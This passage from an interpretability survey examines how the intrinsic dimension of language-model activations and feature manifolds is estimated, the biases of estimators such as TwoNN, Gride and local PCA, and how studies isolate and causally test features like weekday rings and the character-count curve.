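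Bi and Lafaye de Micheaux attribute the failure of the PCA methods to many small eigenvalues adding up. CA-PCA is especially vulnerable because it treats all variance outside the leading directions as curvature and adds part of it back. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 per coordinate contributes only 0.001 of such variance in ten dimensions, but 0.41 in 4,096 dimensions, more than the true variance of any arc shorter than a third of the unit circle. CA-PCA, the best method on clean synthetic data, could therefore be one of the worst on raw activations.

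Methods based on neural networks, such as LIDL and FLIPD, have a similar problem. In *Why We Need New Benchmarks for Local Intrinsic Dimension Estimation*, Tempczyk, Filipiak and colleagues (2026) converted the same manifold into several types of data, preserving its structure, to compare networks designed for different inputs. Accuracy on simple manifolds did not carry over from one type to another. They also made popular datasets harder in specific ways and applied transformations that change the dimension by a known amount, and leading methods failed these tests.

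The last kind of test does not require knowing the true dimension, so it would suit features in language models. For example, if an analyst rescales a feature's activations to equal length and then multiplies each by a random strength, the estimated dimension should normally rise by one. If it does not, the estimator is unlikely to measure the original dimension correctly.

The table shows the direction of each bias, where "up" means the estimate is too high. The entries are based on the calculations above and on tests with synthetic data and images, none of which used language model activations.

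| Estimator | Noise | Curvature | Thin sampling in high dimension | Uneven density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levina–Bickel | Up, more slowly at large k | Up on a circle, none on a two-dimensional sphere, down on higher spheres | Strongly down | Strongly down in high dimension |
| TwoNN | Strongly up, and worse with more data | Small, because the neighbourhoods are small | Down | Strongly down in high dimension |
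| Gride | Up at low ranks, less at high ranks | As for Levina–Bickel at high ranks | Down | As for Levina–Bickel |
| Correlation dimension | Up, but the most resistant in one comparison | Small on the curved manifolds tested | Strongly down above about 10 dimensions | Gives dense regions more weight |
| Local PCA | Strongly up when there are many spare directions | Up, towards the span dimension | Small on flat data, but never above k | Strongly down in high dimension |
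| CA-PCA | In 10 dimensions, small up to about 10 per cent of the radius, then strongly up; probably severe in thousands | Small if the sample is dense | Up, towards the span dimension | Down, but less than local PCA |
| DANCo | Strongly up | Up on thinly sampled spheres | Small on balls and spheres | Strongly down in high dimension |
| Full correlation integral | Small until the noise approaches the spread of the data | Up, unless applied at several scales | Small on flat data | Small on the flat data tested |

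## Estimates for whole layers of language models

Many published dimension estimates for language models describe a whole layer instead of a single feature. Researchers run thousands of unrelated texts through a model, take one activation per text at each layer, and estimate the dimension of each layer's set of activations. They usually use the last token, the only one whose activation can reflect the entire text, because each activation can depend only on its own token and earlier ones. The estimates are mostly between 5 and 40, although the activations have hundreds or thousands of entries. In most studies, the estimates rise in the early or middle layers and fall later.

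### The rise and fall across layers

In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) measured this profile in OPT-6.7B, Llama-3-8B, Pythia-6.9B, OLMo-7B and Mistral-7B. Each has 32 layers and activations of length 4,096. They drew 50,000 sequences of about 20 words from each of three text collections and divided them into sets of 10,000. They used Gride with neighbour ranks at which the estimate levelled off, typically the 32nd and 64th. Halving or doubling the ranks hardly changed the results.

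The estimates were on the order of 10. In four of the models, a peak began around layer 6 or 7 and had mostly ended by layer 20. OPT's peak lasted from about layer 17 to layer 23. All five models had a second peak near the final layers, but it was as high as the first only in OLMo. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (2026) reports the same mid-layer peak in TwoNN estimates from 50,000 Wikipedia sequences of 100 words. It also reports a late second peak in OLMo, Pythia and Qwen.

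In *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Mabrok (2026) studied six smaller models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. He pooled the activations from every token position in a set of Wikipedia passages, which gave about 1,800 per layer. The highest TwoNN estimates were between 19.2 and 22.1. The Levina–Bickel estimates peaked between 23.1 and 29.8 and fell to between 11.2 and 17.4 at the final layer.

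These peaks hardly varied between models, although the activation vectors had from 768 to 2,048 components. This agreement is weaker evidence of a common dimension than it seems, because with 1,800 points both estimators underestimate by more as the true dimension rises, which makes different models look more alike. Mabrok's points are also not independent, because many come from the same passage.

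The hump is clearer in some parts of a network than in others. Joshi, Bhatt and Modi (2025), in *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models*, gave multiple-choice questions to 28 open models and applied TwoNN, Gride and the Levina–Bickel estimator at the last token. They found a clear hump in the outputs of the MLPs, the parts of each layer that process one token at a time and add their result to the activation. The estimates for the activation itself ranged from about 5 to 37 and changed more smoothly, often in one direction only. Cheng and colleagues found a peak in the activation itself, but their sequences ended in many different words, whereas multiple-choice prompts follow a template and tend to end the same way.

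### Interpretations of the peak

Cheng and colleagues interpret the peak as an "abstraction phase", in which the model first completes a linguistic analysis of its input. They trained small classifiers, called probes, on the activations from each layer. Probes for surface properties, such as sentence length, became less accurate through the peak. Probes for detecting swapped words, out-of-place words or clauses in the wrong order reached or approached their highest accuracy within it. The accuracy of classifiers for the sentiment of film reviews and for toxic comments also levelled off there.

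The peak depends on training and on word order. It was absent in untrained models and grew during Pythia's training. When the researchers shuffled the words in the texts, the estimates stayed low in every layer. However, they chose the neighbour ranks separately for ordered and shuffled text, which weakens the comparison. The ranks matched in only 3 of the 15 combinations of model and text collection, and differed by a factor of two to four in the others. Since the estimates for ordered text barely changed when the ranks doubled, the mismatch probably explains only a small part of the difference between ordered and shuffled text.

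Across the same 15 combinations, an earlier peak went with better prediction of the next token (a rank correlation of 0.65 between the peak's starting layer and the prediction error). The link between a higher peak and lower prediction error was weaker (−0.46, p = 0.09). The 15 combinations come from only five models, so they are far from independent. Cheng and colleagues call for experiments that could establish causation.

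Joshi and colleagues link the peak to the point at which a model's answer settles. They decoded predictions directly from the activations of intermediate layers, and on science questions the accuracy of these predictions in Llama models rose most sharply just after the peak. They describe this evidence as correlational. Mabrok proposes that each layer's activations lie on one smooth, connected manifold, whose dimension grows while the model incorporates context and shrinks as it approaches a prediction. The dimension estimates cannot confirm this proposal, because TwoNN returns a number for any cloud of distinct points, including separate clusters.

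### The effect of the words in the sample

Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026), in *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, show that the estimate depends on how many different words the sampled texts end in. They built datasets of 10,000 Wikipedia passages, each ending in a noun, and varied the number of different final nouns from 1 to 10,000. They applied Gride to the last token's activations in every layer of Qwen3-8B.

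Activations for the same word tend to lie close together. If every noun occurs m times, the nearest m − 1 neighbours of an activation are therefore usually the other occurrences of its noun. Gride uses two neighbours, of ranks k/2 and k. When k is less than m, both neighbours usually have the same noun as the activation, and the estimate describes how context changes the activation of a single word. When k/2 is at least m, both have other nouns, and the estimate describes how different words are arranged. The estimate shifts from the first to the second as k increases from m to 2m.

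The measurements fit this account closely. Osman and colleagues plotted the estimates against k/m for six values of k from 16 to 512, and the curves nearly coincided. They also found the switch at the predicted point in seven other models and with the Levina–Bickel estimator. The clustering that the argument assumes was almost perfect in early and middle layers. In the last layers, the share of neighbours with the same noun fell to between 0.2 and 0.4 for the most varied datasets, still far above chance.

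The number of passages per word can change which kind of word has the higher estimated dimension. In a sample of 10,000 passages with k = 128, activations for nouns had a higher estimated dimension than activations for prepositions in almost every layer. The sample contained more than 2,600 different nouns but about 43 prepositions, or roughly 4 passages per noun and 230 per preposition. The estimate for nouns therefore reflected differences between words, while the estimate for prepositions mostly reflected differences between contexts. With 25 words of each kind and 400 passages per word, prepositions had the higher estimated dimension.

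Among 10,000 random English sequences, several hundred will end in "the", while most other words will each end only a few. A layer's estimated intrinsic dimension therefore combines the variation among activations for the same common word with the variation between activations for different rare words.

Osman and colleagues also found a sharp second peak in late layers for datasets near the switching point, which they attribute to the switch. The late peaks in the studies of ordinary text could have the same cause. The mid-layer peak is more robust, since it appeared on both sides of the switch.

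### The argument that dimension cannot rise

Schulte and Rügamer object that a rising profile cannot show the true dimension. Their argument relies on Lipschitz maps, which increase the distance between any two points by at most a fixed factor. The linear layers, activation functions and normalisation steps of a neural network are all Lipschitz. Standard self-attention, which combines information from different tokens, is Lipschitz only when its inputs are bounded. A composition of Lipschitz maps is also Lipschitz.

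The proof uses the pointwise dimension, the limit of log P(r)/log r for a ball of shrinking radius r. The map f sends every point within distance r of x to a point within distance Lr of f(x). The larger ball around f(x) therefore contains at least as much probability:

P_after(Lr) ≥ P_before(r).

Taking logarithms and dividing by log(Lr) reverses the inequality, because log(Lr) is negative for small r. The constant log L becomes negligible compared with log r as r shrinks, so a Lipschitz map can lower the dimension, for example by flattening a surface into a curve, but cannot raise it. The result holds separately for each part of a union of manifolds.

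Schulte and Rügamer conclude that a network's layers can only preserve or reduce the intrinsic dimension. Yet their Gride estimates, computed on the last tokens of 10,000 Wikipedia prompts, rose in the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B. A constant bias could not produce this rise if the true dimension stayed the same or fell, so they consider the estimates unreliable even for comparing layers.

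### Whole sequences and last tokens

The theorem applies to the complete input and output of each layer. In a language model, the complete input is the list of activations for all the tokens in the text. The last token's activation at one layer is not a function of its activation at the previous layer alone, because self-attention adds information from earlier tokens.

A small example shows the difference. Suppose every text has two tokens, with activations h₁ and h₂. The second token is always the same, while h₁ varies over a surface. A simple attention step adds the first activation to the second:

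h₂′ = h₂ + h₁.

Before this step, the last token's activation is a single point, with dimension 0. Afterwards it traces a copy of the surface and has dimension 2. The step is Lipschitz, and the pair of activations has dimension 2 both before and after it, so the rise in dimension at the last token doesn't violate the theorem.

The theorem does limit the dimension of the last activation. That activation is part of the whole list, so its dimension cannot exceed the list's, which cannot exceed that of the model's input. For 20 tokens that each vary independently in d dimensions, the limit is 20d. Below that limit, the dimension at the last token can rise from one layer to the next. Schulte and Rügamer note that the last activation depends on the entire text, but they still treat the rise in its dimension as a violation, which does not follow from their theorem. The same problem affects Mabrok's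 estimates, because each activation he pooled also depends on other tokens.

The argument is stronger for convolutional image classifiers, where researchers measure a layer's whole output. Schulte and Rügamer found that estimates also rise in these networks, even among images of a single category. Estimates at a finite scale can therefore rise even when the true dimension cannot increase.

### Zero dimension and finite scale

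Schulte and Rügamer also show that the exact dimension of a language model's activations is zero at every layer, because the number of possible texts is countable. If a text has probability c, then a ball of any radius r around its activation has probability P(r) of at least c, so log P(r)/log r tends to zero as r shrinks. The same reasoning would apply to digital images, which form a finite set. They make an exception for images on the grounds that light varies continuously and digitisation only approximates it, whereas words are discrete from the start.

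The limit applies only at radii far smaller than any an analyst could use. If a text has a probability of one in a billion, the proof guarantees a quotient below 0.1 only for radii under 10⁻⁹⁰. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ texts of 20 tokens, and a sample of 10,000 is far too small to resolve the gaps between them.

An estimate of dimension at a finite scale can be informative even when the dimension in the limit of small distances is zero. For example, ten thousand points on a square grid have dimension zero in the strict sense. But at distances well above the grid spacing and well below the side of the square, a neighbour-based estimate would be about 2, which is the useful value for most purposes.

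A Lipschitz map can also raise the dimension measured at a finite scale. For example, if one coordinate of the activations varies by about 1 and ten others vary by about 0.001, an ideal estimator that uses distances of about 0.1 would return 1, because the small variations are undetectable at that scale. If the next layer multiplies the ten small coordinates by 1,000, the same estimator would return 11. The exact dimension is 11 in both layers, but the second layer has made ten existing variables large enough to detect. Schulte and Rügamer suggest that any reliable estimator should at least give a profile that never rises in a Lipschitz network. The estimator in this example would fail that test even though it correctly describes the data at its scale.

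This reply shows that profiles can rise, but not why they do. Schulte and Rügamer found that in early layers, the average distances to near and distant neighbours grew by similar amounts, so their ratios moved closer to 1, which raises the estimate. The activations also became longer, but length alone cannot explain the rise, because multiplying all distances by the same factor leaves their ratios unchanged. A better explanation is that each layer adds a contribution that differs between almost any two texts, which increases every squared distance by a similar amount, as independent noise does. The estimate would rise in the same way whether the added variation was noise or information about the context.

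### The match with entropy

Schulte and Rügamer propose that the profiles reflect how evenly the variance of the activations spreads over linear directions. They subtracted the mean from the activations and calculated the entropy of the variance shares, which is the logarithm of the entropy-based effective rank. In all three language models, the entropy had nearly the same profile as the Gride estimates, rising strongly in the early layers and falling later. They found similar matches in convolutional networks and vision transformers. An advantage of entropy is that it can rise under a Lipschitz map, since a layer can amplify weak directions.

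The two quantities are not interchangeable, despite the match. Giving all three harmonics of the three-harmonic curve equal variance would raise its effective rank from 4.5 to 6, while its intrinsic dimension would stay at 1. In the experiments by Osman and colleagues, the entropy is a single number for each dataset and layer, but the Gride estimate changed substantially as k passed the switching point. Entropy may therefore explain why the profiles share a shape across scales, but it cannot explain the value of the estimate at each scale.

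Estimates for single texts are also low. *Unveiling Intrinsic Dimension of Texts* (Pedashenko, Kushnareva and colleagues, 2025) treated the activations of all the tokens in a text as a cloud of points and estimated the cloud's dimension for each of more than 170,000 texts. Its main estimator is based on how the points join into clusters as the scale grows. Most well-formed texts had a dimension between 5 and 15, with averages of about 8 for scientific prose and 10.5 for fiction and opinion. The estimates correlated only weakly with how evenly the activations were spread over directions.

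Pedashenko and colleagues also suggest that the clouds have a linear dimension of about 60, far above their local dimension of about 10. They estimated the linear dimension indirectly, as the number of principal components whose combined share of the variance correlated most strongly with the local estimate. These results do not directly test the entropy explanation, because they come from comparing texts rather than layers.

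### Token embeddings and the single-manifold assumption

All these interpretations are simpler if a layer's activations form one manifold with the same dimension everywhere. Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, tested this for token embeddings, the fixed vectors a model assigns to the tokens in its vocabulary before processing any context. For each token, they counted the other tokens within each distance and plotted the logarithm of the count against the logarithm of the distance, taking the slope as the local dimension.

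On a manifold that does not bend too sharply, the slope should stay constant. The paper also tested a looser model, the fibre bundle, in which small-scale variation adds extra dimensions. In that model, the slope may fall as the radius grows, but it may not rise. The test rejected a model at a token if a change in slope that the model forbids was significant at the 0.001 level.

| Model | Tokens in vocabulary | Tokens that reject a manifold | Median dimension, smaller radii | Median dimension, larger radii |
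|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 389 | 14 |
| Llemma 7B | 32,016 | 33 | 4,096 | 11 |
| Mistral 7B | 32,016 | 40 | 48 | 6 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 108 | 5 |

The test rejected the manifold model at only about one token in a thousand. A single irregular point is enough to rule out a smooth manifold, but the test cannot show whether the remaining tokens fit one. Robinson and colleagues acknowledge that a manifold with very sharp bends could produce the same rejections. The test also rejected the fibre bundle model at a few tokens in GPT-2, Llemma and Mistral, but at none in Pythia.

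A more serious problem for layer-wide estimates is that local dimension varies too much for a single number to describe these sets of vectors. At smaller radii, the middle half of Mistral's tokens had dimensions from 9 to 220. Llemma's value of 4,096 equals the full length of its embeddings and more likely reflects an upper limit of the method than a real dimension, but the variation is too large even without it.

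Mabrok accepts this result for embeddings but argues that a manifold emerges from the first layer onwards, where his two estimators give more consistent results. Two estimators can agree on the average dimension even if the local dimension varies, so testing his hypothesis requires a local test like the one Robinson and colleagues applied to embeddings.

### Why a layer's dimension cannot set a feature's width

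In the additive picture, an activation is the sum of one point from the manifold of each feature active on that token. If the features vary independently and their contributions do not cancel, the local dimension is the sum of the active features' intrinsic dimensions, counting each varying strength as one dimension. Different sets of features can have the same total, so the total does not determine how the dimensions are divided among them. For example, a total of 20 could come from 20 ordinary directions of varying strength, from a weekday ring of varying strength and 18 such directions, or from four features with five dimensions each.

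Different texts activate different features, so the pooled activations form a union of many such sums. The dimensions of these sums can differ widely, and TwoNN combines them by averaging their reciprocals. If half the activations had a local dimension of 5 and the other half 50, an otherwise perfect TwoNN estimate would be about 9, which is not the dimension of either half.

Rare features barely affect a layer's estimate. A feature active on one token in 10,000 appears about once in each set that Cheng and colleagues used, so the estimate would be practically the same whether the feature's manifold were a curve or a ten-dimensional shape.

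Layer-wide estimates may not be accurate even for the total dimension. If several dozen features are active on a token and their strengths vary independently, the local dimension should be at least several dozen, which is higher than most layer-wide estimates. The estimates may be too low because sparse sampling lowers them, or the true dimension may be smaller because the features' strengths vary together. Layer-wide measurements can't distinguish between these explanations.

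Even an exact estimate of a layer's intrinsic dimension would not limit the width of a block, because a linear decoder needs as many directions as the feature spans. The character-count curve, for example, adds only one or two coordinates to the layer's total but spans about six directions. To choose the block's width, an analyst needs activations in which the feature is present and must separate its contribution from those of other features.

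## Separating one feature's activations from the rest

Other features active on the same token add dimensions to the estimate, so the analyst must remove their contributions before measuring one feature. With labelled data, the analyst can vary one concept and average over everything else. Without labels, the analyst can look for a group of dictionary atoms that represent the same manifold and keep only that group's part of the reconstruction.

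### The effect of other active features

Suppose a feature traces a circle of radius 1, and a second feature adds a vector perpendicular to the circle's plane, with a length that varies independently between 0 and 1. The activations then lie on the side of a cylinder, so TwoNN gives a dimension of about 2, even though the circle has dimension 1. PCA gives three directions instead of the circle's two.

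Selecting only the tokens on which the circular feature is active does not help, because the second feature varies on those tokens too. If the second feature is active on half of them, half the points lie on a circle and half on a cylinder. TwoNN in effect averages the reciprocals of their dimensions, 1 and 2, so it gives an estimate of about 1.3.

Dozens of other features act much like noise. If they add a total variance V spread over many directions, the formula for noise gives an estimate of 1 + 2V/c² for neighbours a distance c apart on the circle. If V = 1, the circle's own variance, and c = 0.5, the estimate is 9.

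### Templates that vary one concept

The simplest way to isolate a concept is to vary it while keeping the rest of the prompt fixed. Bhalla and colleagues filled a blank in a template with different values, recorded Llama 3.1 8B's layer 19 activation at the last token, and applied PCA to these activations.

| Concept | Template | Activations | Shape | Intrinsic dimension of that shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
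| Colour | "The hex code … is for the color" | About 900 | Paraboloid | 2 |
| Age | "They are … years old." | 99 | Line | 1 |
| Day of the week | "It's [time] on [day]" | 420 | Circle | 1 |
| Year | "The date is [year]" | 199 | Helix | 1 |

The intrinsic dimensions in the table follow from the shapes, not from an estimator. "Line" here means an open curve, which may bend. The colour surface resembles a bowl and has two coordinates: hue, which runs in a circle, and lightness. A plot of two or three components cannot show how many other directions a shape extends into.

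The shape of a feature's manifold may depend on the prompt template. In *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct sentences that each linked a person to a date. The activations at the end of the prompt formed a ring when the question was who came first, but separate clusters when it was about the season. A dimension measured with one template may therefore not hold for the same concept in other text.

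Using many contexts makes the result less dependent on any one of them, but adds variation that PCA may pick up instead of the concept. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026), which follows a model's choices over the rounds of a game, states that PCA on activations from individual games would mix variance from games, layers and conditions. The study therefore averaged activations over games for each combination of round, choice, reasoning level and layer before applying PCA.

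### The character-count curve

The most detailed example of this approach is the character-count curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Gurnee and colleagues removed the line breaks from a collection of prose and put them back at 28 line widths, from 15 to 150 characters. They averaged the layer 2 activations for each character count. The resulting curve has an intrinsic dimension of 1 but spans about six dimensions. It resembles a helix in the first three directions and twists in a more complicated way in the other three.

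Taking one average for each value of a single variable can only trace a curve, so the method guarantees an intrinsic dimension of 1. If the activations also represented a second quantity, such as the model's uncertainty about the count, averaging would hide it. The six-dimensional span is measured from the data, but it depends on which vectors the analyst uses. When Gurnee and colleagues trained probes to recognise the 150 counts and applied PCA to the probes' weights, six components held 82 per cent of the variance, compared with 95 per cent for the averages.

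Gurnee and colleagues also used a crosscoder, a dictionary method that resembles a sparse autoencoder but covers several layers. They found ten features whose activity rose and fell smoothly with the count. At most counts, two of them were active. When they reconstructed the activations from these ten features alone and averaged the results, they got nearly the same curve, with slight kinks near the features' directions.

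### What averaging removes and what it adds

Averaging over n independent contexts turns the other features' contributions into a constant plus a random error. PCA subtracts the constant, and the error has variance V/n, where V is the variance of those contributions across contexts. If V is ten times the variance of the feature of interest, averaging over 1,000 contexts reduces the error variance to 1 per cent of that feature's variance. Averaging also removes differences in the feature's strength, so a cone becomes a ring.

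Averaging can also make the span look too small. If the model's estimate of a value varies around the true value, the average falls inside the curve, just as the midpoint between two points on a circle falls inside the circle. For normally distributed errors with standard deviation s radians, averaging multiplies the variance of the nth harmonic by exp(−n²s²). With s = 0.5, the shares of the three-harmonic curve change from 70, 20 and 10 per cent to about 87, 12 and 2 per cent, so four components reach the 95 per cent cut-off instead of five. The character-count curve probably has some of this blurring, since the probes had a typical error of five characters.

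Averaging can also add structure that does not belong to the concept if the contexts differ systematically between values. A character count of 140 occurs only in texts with lines at least that wide, while a count of 10 occurs at every width. The averages for high counts therefore include anything the activations represent about wide lines. This effect may be small, because Gurnee and colleagues found that the model represents line width only at line breaks. However, some of their count features respond more strongly on wide lines or near the end of a line.

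Word frequency can also distort average activations. *ICLR* (2025) used a prompt that links words into a grid, and the average activations formed a grid that was wider in the middle than at the edges. The study attributes this distortion to how often each word appeared in the prompt.

Regression can remove features that an analyst can label. Engels and colleagues asked Mistral 7B questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. In the later layers, the leading principal components showed no ring for the answer. The researchers predicted each activation from the starting day and the number of days, using a separate term for every value, and subtracted the prediction. The remainder showed a clear ring for the answer. The method works here because the 49 questions combine every starting day with every number of days, so neither variable alone predicts the answer. With unbalanced data,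 the regression could also remove part of the ring.

An analyst can also use the averages to find the feature's subspace and then project the individual activations onto it, which gives an estimator many more points. In a 4,096-dimensional space, a six-dimensional subspace captures only about 0.15 per cent of the variance of features whose directions are unrelated to it, so the projection filters out nearly all of it. Features that share some of the subspace's directions will still contaminate the result.

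### Clustering atoms by direction

All these methods require the analyst to know which concept to look for. Engels and colleagues searched without labels for manifolds, using sparse autoencoders. They reasoned that an autoencoder with only two atoms for a ring would need to activate both at almost every point, which the sparsity penalty discourages. A large autoencoder should instead learn many atoms that point to different parts of the ring, with similar directions for neighbouring parts.

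They therefore clustered the atoms by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. For each cluster, they encoded a large set of activations, dropped those for which no atom in the cluster was active, set the coefficients of atoms outside the cluster to zero, and decoded the result. If the autoencoder has separated the features correctly, this partial reconstruction contains only the cluster's feature.

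Engels and colleagues divided about 25,000 atoms from layer 7 of GPT-2 into 1,000 clusters and inspected about half of the clusters. They found rings for the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century. The main direction in these clusters corresponded to the feature's strength, so they suggest the whole shape is best thought of as a cone.

The Mistral 7B autoencoder had 65,536 atoms, too many for the same clustering method. The researchers instead linked each atom to the two atoms most similar to it, deleted links with a cosine similarity below 0.5, and treated each connected group as a cluster. They inspected about 2,000 of the roughly 2,700 clusters in layer 8. They found the days and months again, but no other obviously interesting feature that was clearly irreducible.

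In an initial test on synthetic data with two circles in perpendicular planes, the method recovered both circles almost exactly. But each data point lay on only one circle, so the test did not show whether the method can separate features that are active together.

Partial reconstructions are also poorly suited to estimating intrinsic dimension. Wherever the same m atoms are active, the reconstructed points lie in the m-dimensional space those atoms span. A neighbour-based estimate may therefore reflect the number of atoms active at each point rather than the dimension of the model's own manifold.

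### The separability and mixture indices

A cluster can also contain several simpler features. Engels and colleagues devised two indices to test whether a two-dimensional set of points is irreducible, meaning that it cannot be split into parts that are independent or that never occur together.

The separability index rotates the axes and measures the mutual information I between the two coordinates a and b, which is zero if they are independent:

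S = min I(a; b), over all rotations.

A low value means that some rotation makes the coordinates nearly independent. The mixture index is the largest share of points that fit into a narrow band:

M = max P(|v·f + c| < ε × root mean square of (v·f + c)), over all directions v and offsets c.

Engels and colleagues set ε to 0.1. If two features never occur together, one of them is zero whenever the other is active, so many points lie along a line and fit into the band. In one synthetic mixture, the band held 64 per cent of the points, compared with 18 per cent for an irreducible set.

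Engels and colleagues calculated both indices for planes formed by successive principal components and ranked the 1,000 GPT-2 clusters by S × (1 − M), using each cluster's average scores. The clusters for days, years and months ranked 9th, 15th and 28th. In a second ranking, based on the better of each cluster's ranks on the two indices, they were 8th, 12th and 105th. The indices therefore narrow the search, but the analyst still has to inspect the clusters. Engels and colleagues do not know whether the other high-ranking clusters represent features they failed to interpret.

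Neither index estimates intrinsic dimension. A ring and a filled disc are both irreducible under the strict definition, because one coordinate limits the range of the other, but the ring has intrinsic dimension 1 and the disc has 2. The tests also cover only two dimensions at a time, so they could miss a feature whose structure appears only in three or more.

### Grouping atoms by co-activation

Clustering by direction can miss a manifold because atoms that represent the same feature need not point in similar directions. Three atoms spaced 120 degrees apart can reconstruct a flat ring, but each pair has a cosine similarity of −0.5. With evenly spaced atoms, a similarity threshold of 0.5 connects neighbours only if there are at least six atoms on the ring, or nine on the three-harmonic curve. With seven atoms on that curve, one for each weekday, neighbours would have a similarity of only 0.30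 and would not be connected.

Bhalla and colleagues therefore group atoms by when they are active. They record each atom i as sᵢ = 1 if it is active and −1 if it is not, and fit an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets:

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ), with the first sum over all pairs of atoms.

The term hᵢ accounts for how often atom i is active. The coupling Jᵢⱼ describes the direct relationship between atoms i and j, and is zero if they are independent given the states of all the others. Two atoms that are correlated only because both tend to be active with a third therefore have zero coupling.

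Two atoms have a positive coupling if they tend to be active together, as when they jointly span a ring, and a negative coupling if they tend to exclude each other, as when one responds to Monday and the other to Thursday. Both are signs of a shared manifold, so the method groups atoms by the size of the coupling and ignores its sign. It then applies PCA to each group's coefficients and checks whether a few components hold most of the variance.

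In Llama 3.1 8B, the method recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias. It also found a group that Bhalla and colleagues had not looked for, which represents the degree of measurement error and imprecision in scientific text. In *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, Goodfire, the company behind this work, describes two atoms at opposite ends of the temperature manifold. One responds to cold weather and the other to extreme heat.

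There is limited evidence that the Ising model is better than simpler measures. Bhalla and colleagues compared five measures on the three leading atoms for each of three concepts, which they had selected using labels. The Ising couplings separated the concepts and cosine similarity did not. However, conditional co-activation (the probability that one atom is active given that another is) also separated them, and it is much easier to calculate.

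Negative couplings are also hard to detect for rare features. If two independent atoms are each active on one token in 10,000, they occur together about once in 100 million tokens, so their never occurring together in a smaller sample is weak evidence that they exclude each other. Bhalla and colleagues describe grouping atoms after training as a workaround, since atoms that respond to several concepts blur the groups. Goodfire is developing dictionaries designed to find manifolds directly.

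### Concepts with few members

Even perfect separation leaves only seven average activations for the days of the week, which is too few for a neighbour-based estimate. If they form a regular heptagon, each point's two nearest neighbours are equally far away. TwoNN uses the ratio of those two distances, which is then 1 for every point. The logarithm of 1 is 0, so the estimate is infinite. For the same heptagon, the original Levina–Bickel estimator gives 1.7 with three neighbours, 2.5 with four, 1.9 with five and 2.4 with six, although the true dimension of the ring is 1.

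This problem can remain even with more values. The 150 character-count averages lie at fairly regular intervals along their curve, whereas TwoNN assumes that points fall at random. For most counts, the two nearest neighbours should be the averages for the counts just above and below, at similar distances, so TwoNN would greatly overestimate the dimension.

Using thousands of individual weekday activations does not help either, because the estimate then describes the contexts instead of the ring.

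Seven averages can still support claims about order and flatness. Seven points can be arranged around a ring in 360 orders if the starting point and direction do not matter, so the chance of calendar order arising at random is one in 360. An analyst who searches four planes for the best ring has about a 1 per cent chance of finding that order by accident. For the twelve months, the chance in a single plane is about one in 20 million.

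To test whether the average activations for the seven days of the week lie close to a plane, the analyst can compare the share of variance in the first two principal components with the share expected if the days were unrelated. Seven perpendicular vectors of equal length span six dimensions once their mean is subtracted, with equal variance in each, so any two principal components hold a third of the variance. A share well above a third is evidence that the averages lie close to a plane. A rank of 6 would be weak evidence against this, because even a small averaging error produces that rank.

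Researchers can also test for a specific shape. *Context Is King* (2026) compares the distances between concepts with those expected on a ring and tests whether the match is statistically significant. Across eight models, a better match correlated with a cleaner ring in PCA plots (rank correlation 0.93) and with more accurate answers about which concepts are adjacent (0.83). Tiblias and colleagues find the linear projection that best fits each of several candidate shapes and compare the errors on unseen data. For calendar dates, a circle fitted best in most models, but different shapes often scored similarly, and they needed 500 resampled datasets to choose between them.

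Evidence that the ring is continuous has to come from values between the seven days. Engels and colleagues gave Mistral 7B phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday". In the plane of the weekday ring, the "early" phrases moved towards the previous day and the "late" phrases towards the next. Their Mistral clusters also placed "weekend" between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter" between December and January. These results support a curve with intrinsic dimension 1, but they do not show how many directions it spans, because the researchers looked only at a plane.

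### Testing whether the shape affects the output

A shape in the activations might play no part in the model's behaviour. The simplest test is to disrupt the subspace that contains it. When Gurnee and colleagues set the character-count subspace to zero, the model's predictions became much worse only where the next token was a line break. Tiblias and colleagues reduced Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's accuracy on questions about dates by adding noise to a two-dimensional subspace for dates. The same noise had no detectable effect in random subspaces of fewer than 100 dimensions. These tests show that the model uses information in the subspace, but not that the shape within it matters.

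Engels and colleagues tested the ring more directly by moving an activation to another day's position on it and replacing everything outside the ring's plane with an average. In the early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, this changed the answers almost as much as replacing the entire activation. They also moved activations to points inside and outside the ring and concluded that Mistral uses the angle around the ring to determine the day.

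They repeated the test with the plane found by clustering atoms. In layer 8, where they had found it, the plane worked slightly less well than one fitted to labelled activations. But when they used the same two planes in layer 6, the clustered plane still changed the answers, while the fitted one had almost no effect. This supports the unsupervised method, at least for weekdays.

Another test compares moving an activation along the curve with moving it in a straight line between the same two points. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) drew smooth curves through the average activations for weekdays, months, letters and ages in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B. Moving an activation along the weekday curve shifted the model's answer through the days in order. Moving it along the straight line made the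 probability jump between non-adjacent days, and unrelated tokens sometimes became more likely than any single day.

Distances along the curves also matched distances between the model's output distributions better than straight-line distances did. For ages, the correlation was 0.999 along the curve and 0.36 in a straight line. The 0.999 is weaker evidence than it looks, because any two curves that pass through the same values in the same order at regular intervals give a correlation near 1. Some resemblance to the output is also unsurprising, because layer 28 is close to the end of a 32-layer model and Wurgaft and colleagues grouped the activations by the correct answer. The comparison of paths is stronger evidence, because it involves changing the activation and observing the result.

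None of these comparisons measures how many directions the model uses. Gurnee and colleagues came closest when they altered the model's line breaks by changing activations only within the six-dimensional character-count subspace. Repeating that test with fewer dimensions would show whether the model needs all six.

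## How a dictionary can set a dimension for each feature

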